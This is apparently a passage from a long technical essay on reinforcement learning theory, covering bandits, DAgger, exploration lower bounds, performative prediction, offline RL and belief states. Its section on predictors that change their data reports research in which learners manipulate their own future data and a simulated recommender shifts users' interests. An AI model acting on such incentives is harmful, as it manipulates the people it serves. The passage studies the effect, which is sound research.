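| Contextual bandit | An outside source picks the situation and the learner picks the action | The rewards of the other actions |
| Reinforcement learning | The learner's actions affect every later situation | The rewards of the other actions, and the situations they would have led to |

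In online learning, the data need not come from one distribution. For example, a weather forecaster states a chance of rain each morning and sees by evening whether it rained. The climate may change, but the forecaster can use each day's outcome to score any other forecast, and so has no need to explore.

Active learning shows that influence over the data can help a great deal. Suppose a material fails above some unknown temperature, and there are a million possible values for it. An engineer who always tests the middle remaining value rules out half the candidates each time, so 20 error-free tests are enough to find the limit. In the search for the secret sequence, each episode removes only one candidate.

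A contextual bandit loses some feedback, but not much. Suppose a doctor chooses between two treatments at random, and we want to rate a million rules for choosing a treatment from a patient's test results. Each outcome helps us rate every rule that would have chosen the same treatment. To estimate a rule's average reward, we can double the reward when the doctor's choice matches the rule's, count it as zero otherwise, and average over all patients. The rewards then range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so Hoeffding's inequality requires four times as many examples, or about 3,500 patients. But with 20 choices in a row, random choices match any particular sequence only about once in a million episodes.

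The 3,500 patients also suffer the consequences of the random choices. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a standard framework for supervised learning that leaves out such consequences, because it counts only mistakes made after a learning period has ended.

### Errors that compound

Imitation learning provides correct answers to learn from, as in supervised learning, but the learner must act in changing situations, as in control. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records an expert performing a task and trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. This training is supervised learning, but once the policy is in use, its own actions determine which states it encounters.

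Suppose a car learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver. At each step on the road, the learned policy has a 0.001 probability of making an error that takes the car off the road. The recordings contain no examples of a car off the road, so we assume that the car never returns, and that it spends the step with the error and every later step off the road. The expected number of steps off the road is about 4.9 in a 100-step drive and about 18.8 in a 200-step drive. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number because a longer drive has more chances for an error and more steps left after one.

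Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general bound from earlier work. Let ε be the policy's error rate on the states that the expert visits, T the number of steps, and J the total cost of a policy, with each step costing at most 1. If π is the learned policy and π\* the expert's, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + T^{2}\varepsilon$$

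In some problems, the extra loss does grow with the square of T. If the 100 steps were separate prediction problems, we would expect only Tε = 0.1 errors.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts like behaviour cloning, by training a policy on recordings of the expert. The policy then performs the task, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. DAgger adds these labelled states to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. If the car drifts towards the verge, the next training set includes examples of how to steer back.

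How much this helps depends on how costly a single mistake is. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now compare two drives, one in which the learner hands over to the expert after t steps and another in which it hands over one step later. The costs differ by at most u times the chance that the learner and the expert disagree at that step. Adding up these differences over all T steps gives

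$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + uT\varepsilon$$

where ε is now the error rate on the states that the learner itself visits. If the expert could return to the road within five steps, u would be about 5, and the extra cost over 100 steps would be at most 0.5 instead of 4.9. If the road runs along a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

Ross and colleagues treated each round of DAgger as a round of online learning and proved that DAgger finds a policy with nearly this guarantee. The policy's error rate is close to that of the best single policy on all the states collected, so it can still be high if no available policy imitates the expert well. The number of rounds DAgger needs grows roughly in proportion to uT.

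In reinforcement learning, the learner's policy shapes its data, and the learner also has to try other actions to find out whether they are better. DAgger has only the first difficulty, because an expert supplies the right action in every state the learner reaches. But getting those actions from an expert on demand may be expensive or impossible.

Later work found that the quadratic growth is not inevitable even without such an expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Added up over a demonstration, these losses measure how probable the policy makes the whole sequence of expert actions. Suppose that the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite set Π of candidate policies. After n demonstrations, the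 learner's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most the order of

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where R is the highest possible total reward. The number of steps does not appear separately. If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals the number of steps and the shortfall grows linearly. In terms of the car, the data limit the chance that it departs from the expert at any point during a drive. For longer drives, the error rate per step must therefore be lower, whereas the example above kept it at 0.001.

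The improvement depends on using the same rule at every step. The quadratic growth returns if the learner has to fit a separate rule for each step, and it can be unavoidable when the expert acts randomly. Foster and colleagues showed that, under the conditions of their theorem, access to an expert during training cannot improve the guarantee in general. They still expect such access to help in practice, and think existing theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

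With continuous actions such as steering angles, the problem can be much worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied systems in which disturbances die out by themselves, with or without the expert in control. Even for such systems, they constructed problems in which any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from demonstrations has a larger error in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The learner cannot determine which of two systems it is in, and an action that keeps one stable makes the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate the expert. In their simulation, doing nothing eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

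Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain behaviour cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough and the expert keeps the system stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on this work with two remedies: collecting more varied demonstrations and having the policy commit to several actions at a time.

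Developers now use an idea similar to DAgger to train language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own text and a teacher model scores it, so the feedback concerns situations the student gets into. This method can fail for agents that take many steps. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested whether the cause is compounding error, in which the student's mistakes lead it to states where the teacher's scores are unreliable. In the test, the teacher took over in late states where the two models disagreed most. It did better from there than the student had in every environment, so compounding error cannot be the whole explanation.

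### Is exploration harder than prediction?

The secret sequence has no structure that would let an agent generalize from one attempt to another. Supervised learners handle huge numbers of possible inputs by assuming some structure. The simplest assumption is that y is a weighted sum of d known features of x. If there is also no noise, d well-chosen examples are enough to calculate all the weights. It was a major open problem whether a similar assumption would make reinforcement learning manageable.

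The assumption concerns the optimal action-value function Q\*(s, a), which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Suppose that this is a weighted sum of d known features φ(s, a), with unknown weights θ\*:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \theta^{*}_{i}\,\varphi_{i}(s,a)$$

An agent that knew the d weights could act optimally in every state by choosing the action with the highest value.

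Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that, even when Q\* is linear in d known features, finding a good action takes, in the worst case, a number of trials that is exponential in d or in the number of steps H, whichever is smaller. This holds even if the agent has a simulator in which it can try any action in any state. A supervised learner would receive values of Q\* as labels, but an agent can observe such a value only by acting optimally after its first action, which it does not yet know how to do.

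The proof uses the fact that a d-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Each direction is an action, and θ\* points along one of them. That action is clearly better than the rest early in an episode, but the other actions reveal almost nothing about which one it is. By the last step, its advantage is exponentially small and hidden by the randomness in the rewards, which is the only randomness in the environment. Without that randomness, an algorithm from earlier work would choose a suboptimal action at most d times over any number of episodes.

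*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that the tiny advantage at the last step is not the only source of difficulty. Even if the best action is better than every suboptimal one by at least a fixed amount in every state, the number of trials remains exponential unless the agent has a simulator, which makes it polynomial. In the paper's example, one action out of very many is special, and the agent can learn which one only by taking it or by reaching the last step before the useful part of the episode ends. Every action ends the useful part with a probability of at least one half, so with 20 steps, at most one episode in about 524,000 is still useful at the last step. A simulator lets the agent start at the last step, where the rewards are a weighted sum of the features and ordinary regression can find the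 weights.

These theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they do not show that typical problems are this hard. The example by Wang and colleagues needs about 4,000 features before it contains a million actions. However, *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) cites later proofs that exponentially many trials can be necessary even when the number of actions grows only polynomially with d.

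Reinforcement learning can require too much computing time even when there is enough data. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumes that both Q\* and the optimal state values V\* are weighted sums of known features, and that there are only two or three actions with predictable effects. A moderate amount of data is then enough to find a good policy, but no algorithm can find one in polynomial time unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. A 2023 paper strengthens this result to an exponential lower bound on computing time.

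Supervised learning is also intractable in the worst case, but neural networks manage it anyway, so the same might be true of reinforcement learning. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) addresses this possibility by comparing the two problems directly. It studies block MDPs, in which the agent sees rich observations, such as camera images, that come from a small number of hidden states. Each image determines its hidden state, but the agent does not know the decoding rule, only that it belongs to some set Φ. In the corresponding supervised problem, which is a regression, the learner gets images with labels whose average depends only on the hidden state, and has to predict that average for new images.

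Both problems require only a moderate amount of data, so the comparison concerns computing time. Let H be the number of steps, A the number of actions and S the number of hidden states. Golowich and colleagues proved that for any constant C there is a family of block MDPs in which exploration takes longer than regression by a factor of at least

$$(H A S \log|\Phi|)^{C}$$

Exploration here means finding a set of policies that reaches every hidden state about as often as any policy can. The proof relies on the cryptographic assumption that it is hard to recover a secret string of bits from answers to questions such as "is the number of ones in these positions odd?" when nearly half the answers are wrong.

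A simplified version of the proof shows where the extra difficulty comes from. Suppose each observation contains an equation that links the secret to the hidden state and is correct 51 percent of the time. In regression, the label gives some information about the hidden state. If the label is right 75 percent of the time, the learner can substitute it into the equation and get a statement about the secret alone that is correct 50.5 percent of the time. An exploring agent has no labels, so it has to eliminate the hidden state by combining the equations from two observations in the same episode. The result is correct only 50.02 percent of the time, which makes the secret much harder to extract.

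The same paper shows that a good regression method may be useless to an agent. In another family of block MDPs, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of hidden states. An efficient algorithm then cannot construct labels worth predicting, so access to a regression method does not help it find a rewarding policy. This result relies on a different cryptographic assumption.

The environments in these proofs are artificial, and Golowich and colleagues also list cases where the separation disappears. Reinforcement learning in block MDPs reduces to regression if the learner is given data that already cover the environment well, if each episode has only one step, or if actions have predictable effects. A one-step episode is a contextual bandit, where the learner can explore well enough by choosing actions at random.

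Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, then identified which prediction problem an exploring agent must be able to solve. It is regression on pairs of observations rather than single ones, where the average label depends on the hidden states behind both observations. Under a mild condition, the ability to solve this problem is necessary and sufficient for exploring any block MDP efficiently. If the agent can return to any observation it has already seen and continue from there, regression on single observations is enough. In a broader class called low-rank MDPs, the corresponding single-observation regression is not enough even with such resets, again under a cryptographic assumption.

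Work by Rohatgi and Foster makes the contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised learning less sharp. In a block MDP, a good enough predictor can do the hard computation, but the agent still has to decide where to collect the predictor's training data.

### Predictors that change their data

Tarbouriech and colleagues write that a supervised learning algorithm's performance, unlike a reinforcement learning algorithm's, "does not influence the data it will later observe". This is true by definition in the standard supervised setting, but often false once people act on the predictions. Interconnects' *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* gives the example of a company that trains a model to keep subscribers from cancelling. The model adds emojis to email subject lines, which wins over some wavering customers and annoys some loyal ones. The company then trains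 its next model on the customers who remain.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of such cases. A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it is about, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto another road. Let θ stand for the parameters of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

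$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\left[\,\ell(z;\theta)\,\right]$$

In ordinary supervised learning, the data distribution D(θ) does not depend on the model's parameters θ. Reinforcement learning also fits the formula, with the policy as the model and its trajectories as the data. Any performative prediction problem can in turn be written as a reinforcement learning or contextual bandit problem. Once a model is in use, its influence over the data therefore does not distinguish supervised learning from reinforcement learning.

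It is more useful to distinguish a learner whose data shift from one whose objective accounts for the shift. Most companies respond to shifting data by retraining. Each time, they choose the model with the lowest loss on the latest data, ignoring how the previous model affected those data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data that result from deploying it would return the same model. They call it performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that result from its own deployment.

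The two can differ, as a bank version of their biased-coin example shows. The bank has equal numbers of riskier and safer applicants. It charges more interest when it predicts a higher risk of default, and the higher interest makes default more likely. If it forecast 50 percent for everyone, 70 percent of the riskier applicants and 30 percent of the safer ones would default. Every 10 points it adds to a forecast raise the default rate by 2 points, and lowering a forecast has the opposite effect. The table shows the results for the riskier applicants, and those for the safer applicants mirror them.

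| Model | Forecast | Actual default rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, trained on the original data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable model, after repeated retraining | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Model with the lowest performative risk | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

Retraining moves the forecast from 70 to 74 percent, then to 74.8 percent, and so on towards 75 percent, where it matches the actual default rate. At that point, the bank's data contain no sign that a different model would do better. The optimal model's forecasts are too extreme, but its squared error is lower because its extreme interest rates make it easier to predict who will default. A learner that minimizes performative risk therefore benefits from pushing risky customers into default, while one that only retrains also influences customers but does not take this into account.

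Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. But a stable model can perform badly, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can actively shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the truth, so accurate forecasts do not show that a predictor is harmless.

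The explore-exploit dilemma returns when the learner aims for the optimal model. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that a model's stability can be judged in hindsight from the data it brought about, whereas its optimality depends on what would have happened under other models. The bank cannot know how customers would respond to a forecast of 83 percent until it makes one, unless it already understands how they respond to interest rates. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) therefore designed an algorithm that explores different models while keeping regret low.

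The learner gets more feedback than a bandit algorithm does. After using one model, it has a sample of customers and outcomes, and can calculate the loss of every other model on that sample. It only has to explore how the distribution shifts, so the regret bound depends on the complexity of those shifts, not the complexity of the loss. A bank that turns applicants away gets less feedback, because it never finds out whether they would have repaid, so its problem is closer to an ordinary contextual bandit.

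It is not always obvious whether a learner takes account of the shift. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a test in which a learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so predicting 0 for each gives the lowest immediate error. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, however, the other stops varying at the next step. The false prediction adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but can reduce later errors by more. Learners given ordinary training passed the test, because they learned to predict values near 0.

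The result could change when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst ones with copies of the best. The loss function was the same, but this selection favored learners that had made their own future data easier to predict, and many runs learned the false prediction. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made users' interests change sooner, faster and by more. The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

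## Can an agent learn as well from data that another agent collected?

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed set of records without taking new actions. A hospital might use years of records of treatments and outcomes to find a better treatment policy without experimenting on patients. The learner still aims to choose good actions, as in any control problem, but it no longer influences its data, so its whole task before deployment is inference. Offline learning therefore tests the view that an agent has to tackle inference and control together. If acting helps an agent only by providing information, a second agent should learn just as well from the first agent's records.

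### Judging a policy from another policy's records

An offline learner has to estimate how well a new policy would do from records of an old one. In the earlier example with two treatments, a doctor chose at random, and doubling the reward whenever the choice matched a rule gave a fair estimate of that rule. Importance weighting extends this to any number of steps. It multiplies the total reward of each recorded episode by the probability of its actions under the new policy π, divided by their probability under the policy π_D that collected the data:

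$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t^{(i)} \mid s_t^{(i)})}{\pi_D(a_t^{(i)} \mid s_t^{(i)})}\right)\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t^{(i)}$$

Here n is the number of episodes and H is the number of steps in each. The environment terms cancel, so the learner needs no model of the environment. The estimate is correct on average as long as π_D has some chance of taking any action that π might take.

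Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a simple example of how this can fail. There is one state with two actions, π_D chooses between them at random, and π always takes action 1. An episode's weight doubles each time π_D takes action 1 and becomes zero if it ever takes action 2. With 20 steps, about one episode in a million gets a weight of about a million, and all the others get zero. An estimate from 1,000 episodes will almost certainly be zero, however good action 1 is. The weights stay manageable only if the two policies are similar. For instance, if no step multiplies the weight by more than 1.05, 20 steps multiply it by at most about 2.65.

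Yet the 1,000 episodes contain the answer. They include about 10,000 uses of action 1, enough to estimate its average reward to within about 0.01 if rewards are 0 or 1. Importance weighting cannot use this information because it compares whole trajectories. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) instead compares how often the two policies visit each state. Jiang and Xie's guarantee for methods that estimate value functions depends on a similar ratio, between the occupancy measure of the new policy and that of the data:

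$$C_{\pi} = \max_{s,a}\frac{d_{\pi}(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}$$

This measures coverage, the extent to which the data include the states and actions that a policy of interest would reach. In the example the measure is 2 instead of a million. With data from the cleaning robot that always climbs straight back out of the cellar, it is infinite for any policy that sweeps there.

Jiang and Xie describe a standard method of this kind that repeatedly fits a value function to rewards plus its own previous estimates. It can diverge even with unlimited data and a one-parameter model that can represent the correct value function exactly.

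Choosing a good policy for collecting the data does not always solve the coverage problem. Suppose that researchers must fix this policy in advance so that others can approve it. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this does little harm in bandits but can be disastrous in MDPs. With S states, A actions and H steps, even the best such policy needs, in the worst case, a number of episodes of at least the order of

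$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

to find a policy within ε of the best. An agent that adapts as it collects data needs a number that grows only polynomially.

To see why, suppose that a wrong action in the earlier search for a secret sequence ends the episode, as in a row of 20 rooms where each has one door to the next room and one that leads out. Random choices still succeed only about once in a million episodes, and no other policy fixed in advance does better for every arrangement of the doors. An agent that remembers its failures needs at most 21 episodes, because it learns the right door in one more room from each failure. A fixed policy no longer needs exponentially many episodes if either the number of states or the number of steps is small.

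### Why offline learners are pessimistic

Suppose a restaurant guide records one good lunch in one visit to restaurant A and 70 good lunches in 100 visits to restaurant B. A learner that picks the higher average will choose A. If A is actually worse, a learner that can keep visiting will correct the mistake after a few bad lunches lower A's average. An offline learner has only the guide's records, so it can't correct its choice this way. The risk of a wrong choice grows with the number of options. If 100 restaurants each serve good lunches half the time and the guide records one visit to each, about 50 will have perfect records.

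Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error, at 95 percent confidence, of 1.36 for A and 0.14 for B. An exploring agent often adds the margin to the average, as UCB algorithms do, and so prefers A. An offline learner can subtract it instead, which gives A a score of −0.36 and B a score of 0.56, so it prefers B. An agent that keeps acting tends to correct its overestimates, and adding the margin protects it from underestimates that would otherwise persist. An offline learner corrects neither kind of error, and subtracting the margin guards against the overestimates that lead it to choose bad actions.

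*A Tutorial* (2025) explains that pessimism lowers the estimated value of states and actions that are rare in the data. The data then need to cover only one good policy, not every policy, and the learner aims to do about as well as that one. However, a pessimistic learner may ignore an excellent option that is rare in the data. Xiao and colleagues do not expect pessimism to help much in the worst case. They also point out that the promising results of offline methods almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Such data favour pessimism but are unrealistic.

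### The tandem experiment

So far, the problem has been missing information in the records. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) examines whether acting still matters when one agent has already learned successfully from the data.

They modelled their experiment on a 1963 study by Richard Held and Alan Hein, described in *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020). Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark and placed them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten walked freely, and its movements pulled the other one around, so both received equivalent visual stimulation. Only the kittens that had walked could later tell a shallow edge from an apparent drop. The result was hard to replicate. In a later experiment, kittens that could not walk also learned to judge depth if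 they had toy cars to watch, so the passive kittens in Held and Hein's study may have just paid less attention. The study is therefore more useful as a model for an experiment than as evidence about learning in general.

Ostrovski and colleagues paired two neural networks with the same architecture and learning rule but different random starting weights. Each network estimated the value of every action in a video game. The active network played, usually taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. The passive network trained on the same batches of data in the same order, and played only in tests. Training lasted 200 million steps, with batches drawn from the latest million.

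Across 57 Atari games, the passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two networks rated different actions highest in more than 75 percent of states on average. Their value estimates tended to be similar for the actions that the active network rated highest, but less so for the alternatives. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the errors grew during training.

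The researchers tested three possible causes. One was bootstrapping, or training a network towards targets that depend on its own current estimates. When they gave the passive network the active network's targets instead, it stopped overestimating but still failed in all but the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but is not its main cause.

The distribution of the data mattered more. The passive network did better relative to the active one when the active network took more random actions and so tried more alternatives. Randomness in the game itself had little effect, because it did not add new actions to the data. Letting the passive network learn from older data helped somewhat, but mostly delayed its decline.

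The remaining cause was function approximation, which means using a network to generalize from recorded cases to others. Too little training was not the cause, because extra training on the same data made the passive network worse. In simple control tasks, the gap was smaller for wider networks and larger for deeper ones. The passive network performed about as well as the active one when the two shared every layer but the last and the passive network trained only that last layer. Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that the main problem was a flexible network extrapolating wrongly to actions that the data cover poorly.

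A small error of this kind can badly hurt a policy's performance. Suppose a policy's preferred action is worth 1.0 and an alternative that makes up 0.1 percent of the data is worth 0.8. If the network values the alternative at 1.1, this adds only 0.00009 to its average squared error, but a policy that takes the highest-valued action will choose the alternative every time. An active network would soon lower its estimate because it would train on the poor results of those choices, while a passive network gets almost no data that could correct the error.

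In a further version, the forked tandem, the researchers trained one network until it played well and then copied it. The original stopped learning but continued to play, and the copy trained on the resulting data. The copy started with the same policy that was producing its data, yet its performance decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when it learned by ordinary regression on the total rewards that followed each action, with no bootstrapping. Its errors on the recorded data were small, so the failure came from actions that were rare in that data.

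Finally, the researchers let both networks play and trained the passive one on a mixture of the two sets of records. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 percent of the data came from the passive network's own games, and it disappeared at 50 percent. Those games contained the states and actions that the passive network's mistakes led to, which the active network's games often lacked. This difference, rather than the total amount of training data, explains the improvement. Interaction therefore corrects errors as well as supplying data. In principle, a learner can do without it by storing a separate value for every state and action, because with enough data on all of them it can avoid extrapolation.

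### What later experiments changed

*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) reproduced the tandem effect with two different training algorithms. In its forked version of the experiment, networks that learned from actual total rewards still got worse, but on most games they declined less than networks that bootstrapped. Bootstrapping may therefore matter more than the 2021 experiments suggested.

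A small share of the learner's own data is not always enough. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024), Lin, D'Oro and colleagues let the passive agent collect 10 percent of a shared dataset and trained both agents on identical batches from it. Across 55 Atari games, the passive agent still did much worse than the active one. The data's coverage was the same for both, so the gap came from how well the data matched each agent's policy. Groups of ten agents that pooled their data had the same difficulty. In most games, the individual members did worse than a single agent that had collected the same total amount alone. They still did better than the passive agent, which suggests that the wider coverage of the pooled data helped.

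Passive agents also tended to do worse when they learned a model of their environment, even though the environment works the same way whoever is acting. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared them with active agents on 31 tasks in robotics and simple games. The agents learned to predict what would happen next and trained their policies inside these predictions. The passive agents' policies exploited errors in the model and led them into unfamiliar states, where the model was even less accurate. An active agent visits the places where its model wrongly predicts high rewards, and the data it collects there correct the model.

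Adding about 10 percent of the agent's own data made a passive agent perform as well as an active one. An agent that collected new data only when its model did unusually badly on its current behaviour needed 5.7 percent on average. In some tasks, passive agents trained on data from an agent that explored for its own sake also matched an active agent trained on the task, though such data were much less useful in hard tasks. Training only on the later, more expert part of the active agent's data made passive agents worse, because experts rarely visit the states that follow a mistake. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend collecting exploration data alongside expert demonstrations.

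Large, diverse datasets further weaken the case for interaction. Agarwal and colleagues reported strong offline results on Atari in 2020, and Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that their own findings differ because the earlier study used more data: all 200 million steps of a training run instead of the latest million. Diversity alone is not enough, though. In *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) found that adding data from related tasks made existing offline methods considerably worse, but that simple methods with larger networks overcame this problem. The tandem effect is thus partly a result of narrow data and limited networks. A broad dataset can spare a new learner much of the exploration because another agent has already done it.

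The source of new data still matters when they are hard to collect. *RECALL* (2026) compares two ways of adding the same number of demonstrations to a robot model's training data. Demonstrations from the usual starting positions raised its success rate only from 59.8 to 60.2 percent. Demonstrations from states in which the model was uncertain during its own attempts raised it to 72.4 percent. As with DAgger, the learner's behaviour determined which states the demonstrations came from.

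### Drawing valid conclusions from a learner's data

Researchers may also want to use an agent's records to estimate something else, such as how much a treatment helps. One obstacle is the negative bias of sample means, and another is that the precision of the data changes as the agent learns. Suppose an algorithm gives treatment A with probability 0.5 at first and 0.02 later. Importance weighting multiplies an outcome under A by 2 in the early phase and by 50 in the late phase, so the error from a late patient has 25 times the variance. How soon the probability falls may depend on luck in the early results. As a result, the final estimate may not follow a normal distribution even in a large study, and the usual confidence intervals can be wrong.

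Syrgkanis and Zhan (2023), in *Post Reinforcement Learning Inference*, correct this with a further set of weights. In the example, we can multiply each patient's term by the square root of the probability of treatment A. An early patient then gets five times the extra weight of a late one, and both terms have the same variance. The algorithm sets this probability before it sees the outcome, so the weight cannot favour good or bad results. In general, the method finds the estimate θ̂ that solves

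$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i\, m(Z_i;\hat{\theta}) = 0$$

Here Z_i is the i-th episode, and m is a function whose expected value is zero at the true θ, whatever happened in earlier episodes. The weights H_i depend only on earlier episodes, so each weighted term still has an expected value of zero. The weights also keep the variance stable, which makes the error approximately normal under the method's conditions. In simulations, standard confidence intervals either missed the true value too often or were unnecessarily wide, while the weighted ones contained it about as often as they should.

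To use the method, the analyst must know the probabilities with which the algorithm chose its actions. The recorded states must include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and the effect of each treatment must be a weighted sum of known features. Exploration must also fade slowly. In one of Syrgkanis and Zhan's applications, the guarantee is useful only if Lα is below 1, where L is the number of treatment stages and α is the rate at which exploration decays. If the probability of exploring after n episodes is n^−α, then in a study with five stages that probability must still be above about 16 percent after 10,000 episodes.

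Efficient control can violate this condition. A bandit algorithm with logarithmic regret tries an inferior arm with a probability that falls roughly as 1/n, which is too fast even with a single stage. When such an algorithm treats its current patients better, it collects less information about the treatments it has stopped using.

### Alternating between acting and analysis

Developers can alternate between online and offline learning. *Statistical Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent learns during a deployment, researchers analyse its data offline, and an improved agent goes into the next deployment. One example is a health app that decides when to send notifications to a user's phone. It can't explore much, because a user who receives too many badly timed messages may delete it. Users and technology also change between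 deployments, so old data can become misleading. An agent with an accurate simulator has less need for this cycle. Developers trained one entirely in simulation to beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo, then deployed it without further learning. Unlike an offline learner, that agent could learn from its own mistakes during training.

The pause between deployments lets researchers test assumptions built into the agent. In *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Shi uses eight weeks of data from six people with diabetes to learn a policy for choosing their insulin doses. Statistical tests indicated that the state should include the last four hours of measurements, not just the last one. With this change, the policy's estimated total reward improved from −90.8 to −52.6, where 0 would mean that blood sugar always stayed in the normal range.

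A few rounds can recover much of the advantage of continuous learning. In the example with 20 rooms, 1,000 episodes of random choices will typically reveal the right doors in about the first ten rooms. If the next round uses those doors and chooses at random only after them, two or three rounds will usually be enough, whereas one fixed policy would need about a million episodes. Larger problems still require more rounds, and the same method would need about ten for 100 rooms.

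## What would the best possible balance look like?

An agent that starts with a prior can, in principle, calculate the best possible balance between exploration and exploitation by treating its own knowledge as part of its situation. A visitor who has had one good lunch at the new restaurant is in a different state from a visitor who has had one bad lunch there. Each lunch moves the visitor to a new state of knowledge, much as taking the cellar door moves the robot from the hall to the cellar.

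### Belief states

A belief state combines the physical state s with the agent's posterior b. Suppose the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Bayes' rule then determines its next posterior, b′. The agent doesn't know in advance what it will observe, but it can calculate how probable each observation is. It averages the predictions of all the environments it considers possible, weighted by their posterior probabilities. It therefore knows the transition probabilities between belief states, even though it does not know those of the physical environment, and the Bellman equation applies:

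$$V^{*}(s,b) = \max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma V^{*}(s', b') \;\middle|\; s, b, a \,\right]$$

Inference now supplies the dynamics of a larger control problem, which the agent can solve by planning alone. The solution is the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected total reward under the prior. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats optimal learning in an unknown MDP as equivalent to solving a second MDP whose states are belief states. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces this idea to work on dual control published in 1961.

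In this formulation, as *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) explains, the agent takes the action with the highest value in the larger problem. An informative action's value already includes the benefit of its information, because the action leads to belief states in which the agent can choose better. Exploration therefore needs no separate bonus. In principle, this removes the dilemma, because the agent has only one number to compare for each action.

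### Three pulls and two arms

Suppose one arm is known to give an average reward of 0.55. A second arm gives a reward of 0 or 1, and at first every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely for it. Kaelbling and colleagues describe how to find the best policy for such a problem by working backwards from the last pull. For each arm the agent could pull first, the table gives the expected total reward from the remaining pulls if the agent chooses as well as possible afterwards.

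| Pulls left | Record of the unknown arm | Known arm next | Unknown arm next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No pulls | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 | One success | 0.55 | 0.667 |
| 1 | One failure | 0.55 | 0.333 |
| 1 | Two successes | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 1 | One success, one failure | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Two failures | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 2 | No pulls | 1.10 | 1.108 |
| 2 | One success | 1.217 | 1.35 |
| 2 | One failure | 1.10 | 0.883 |
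| 3 | No pulls | 1.658 | 1.725 |

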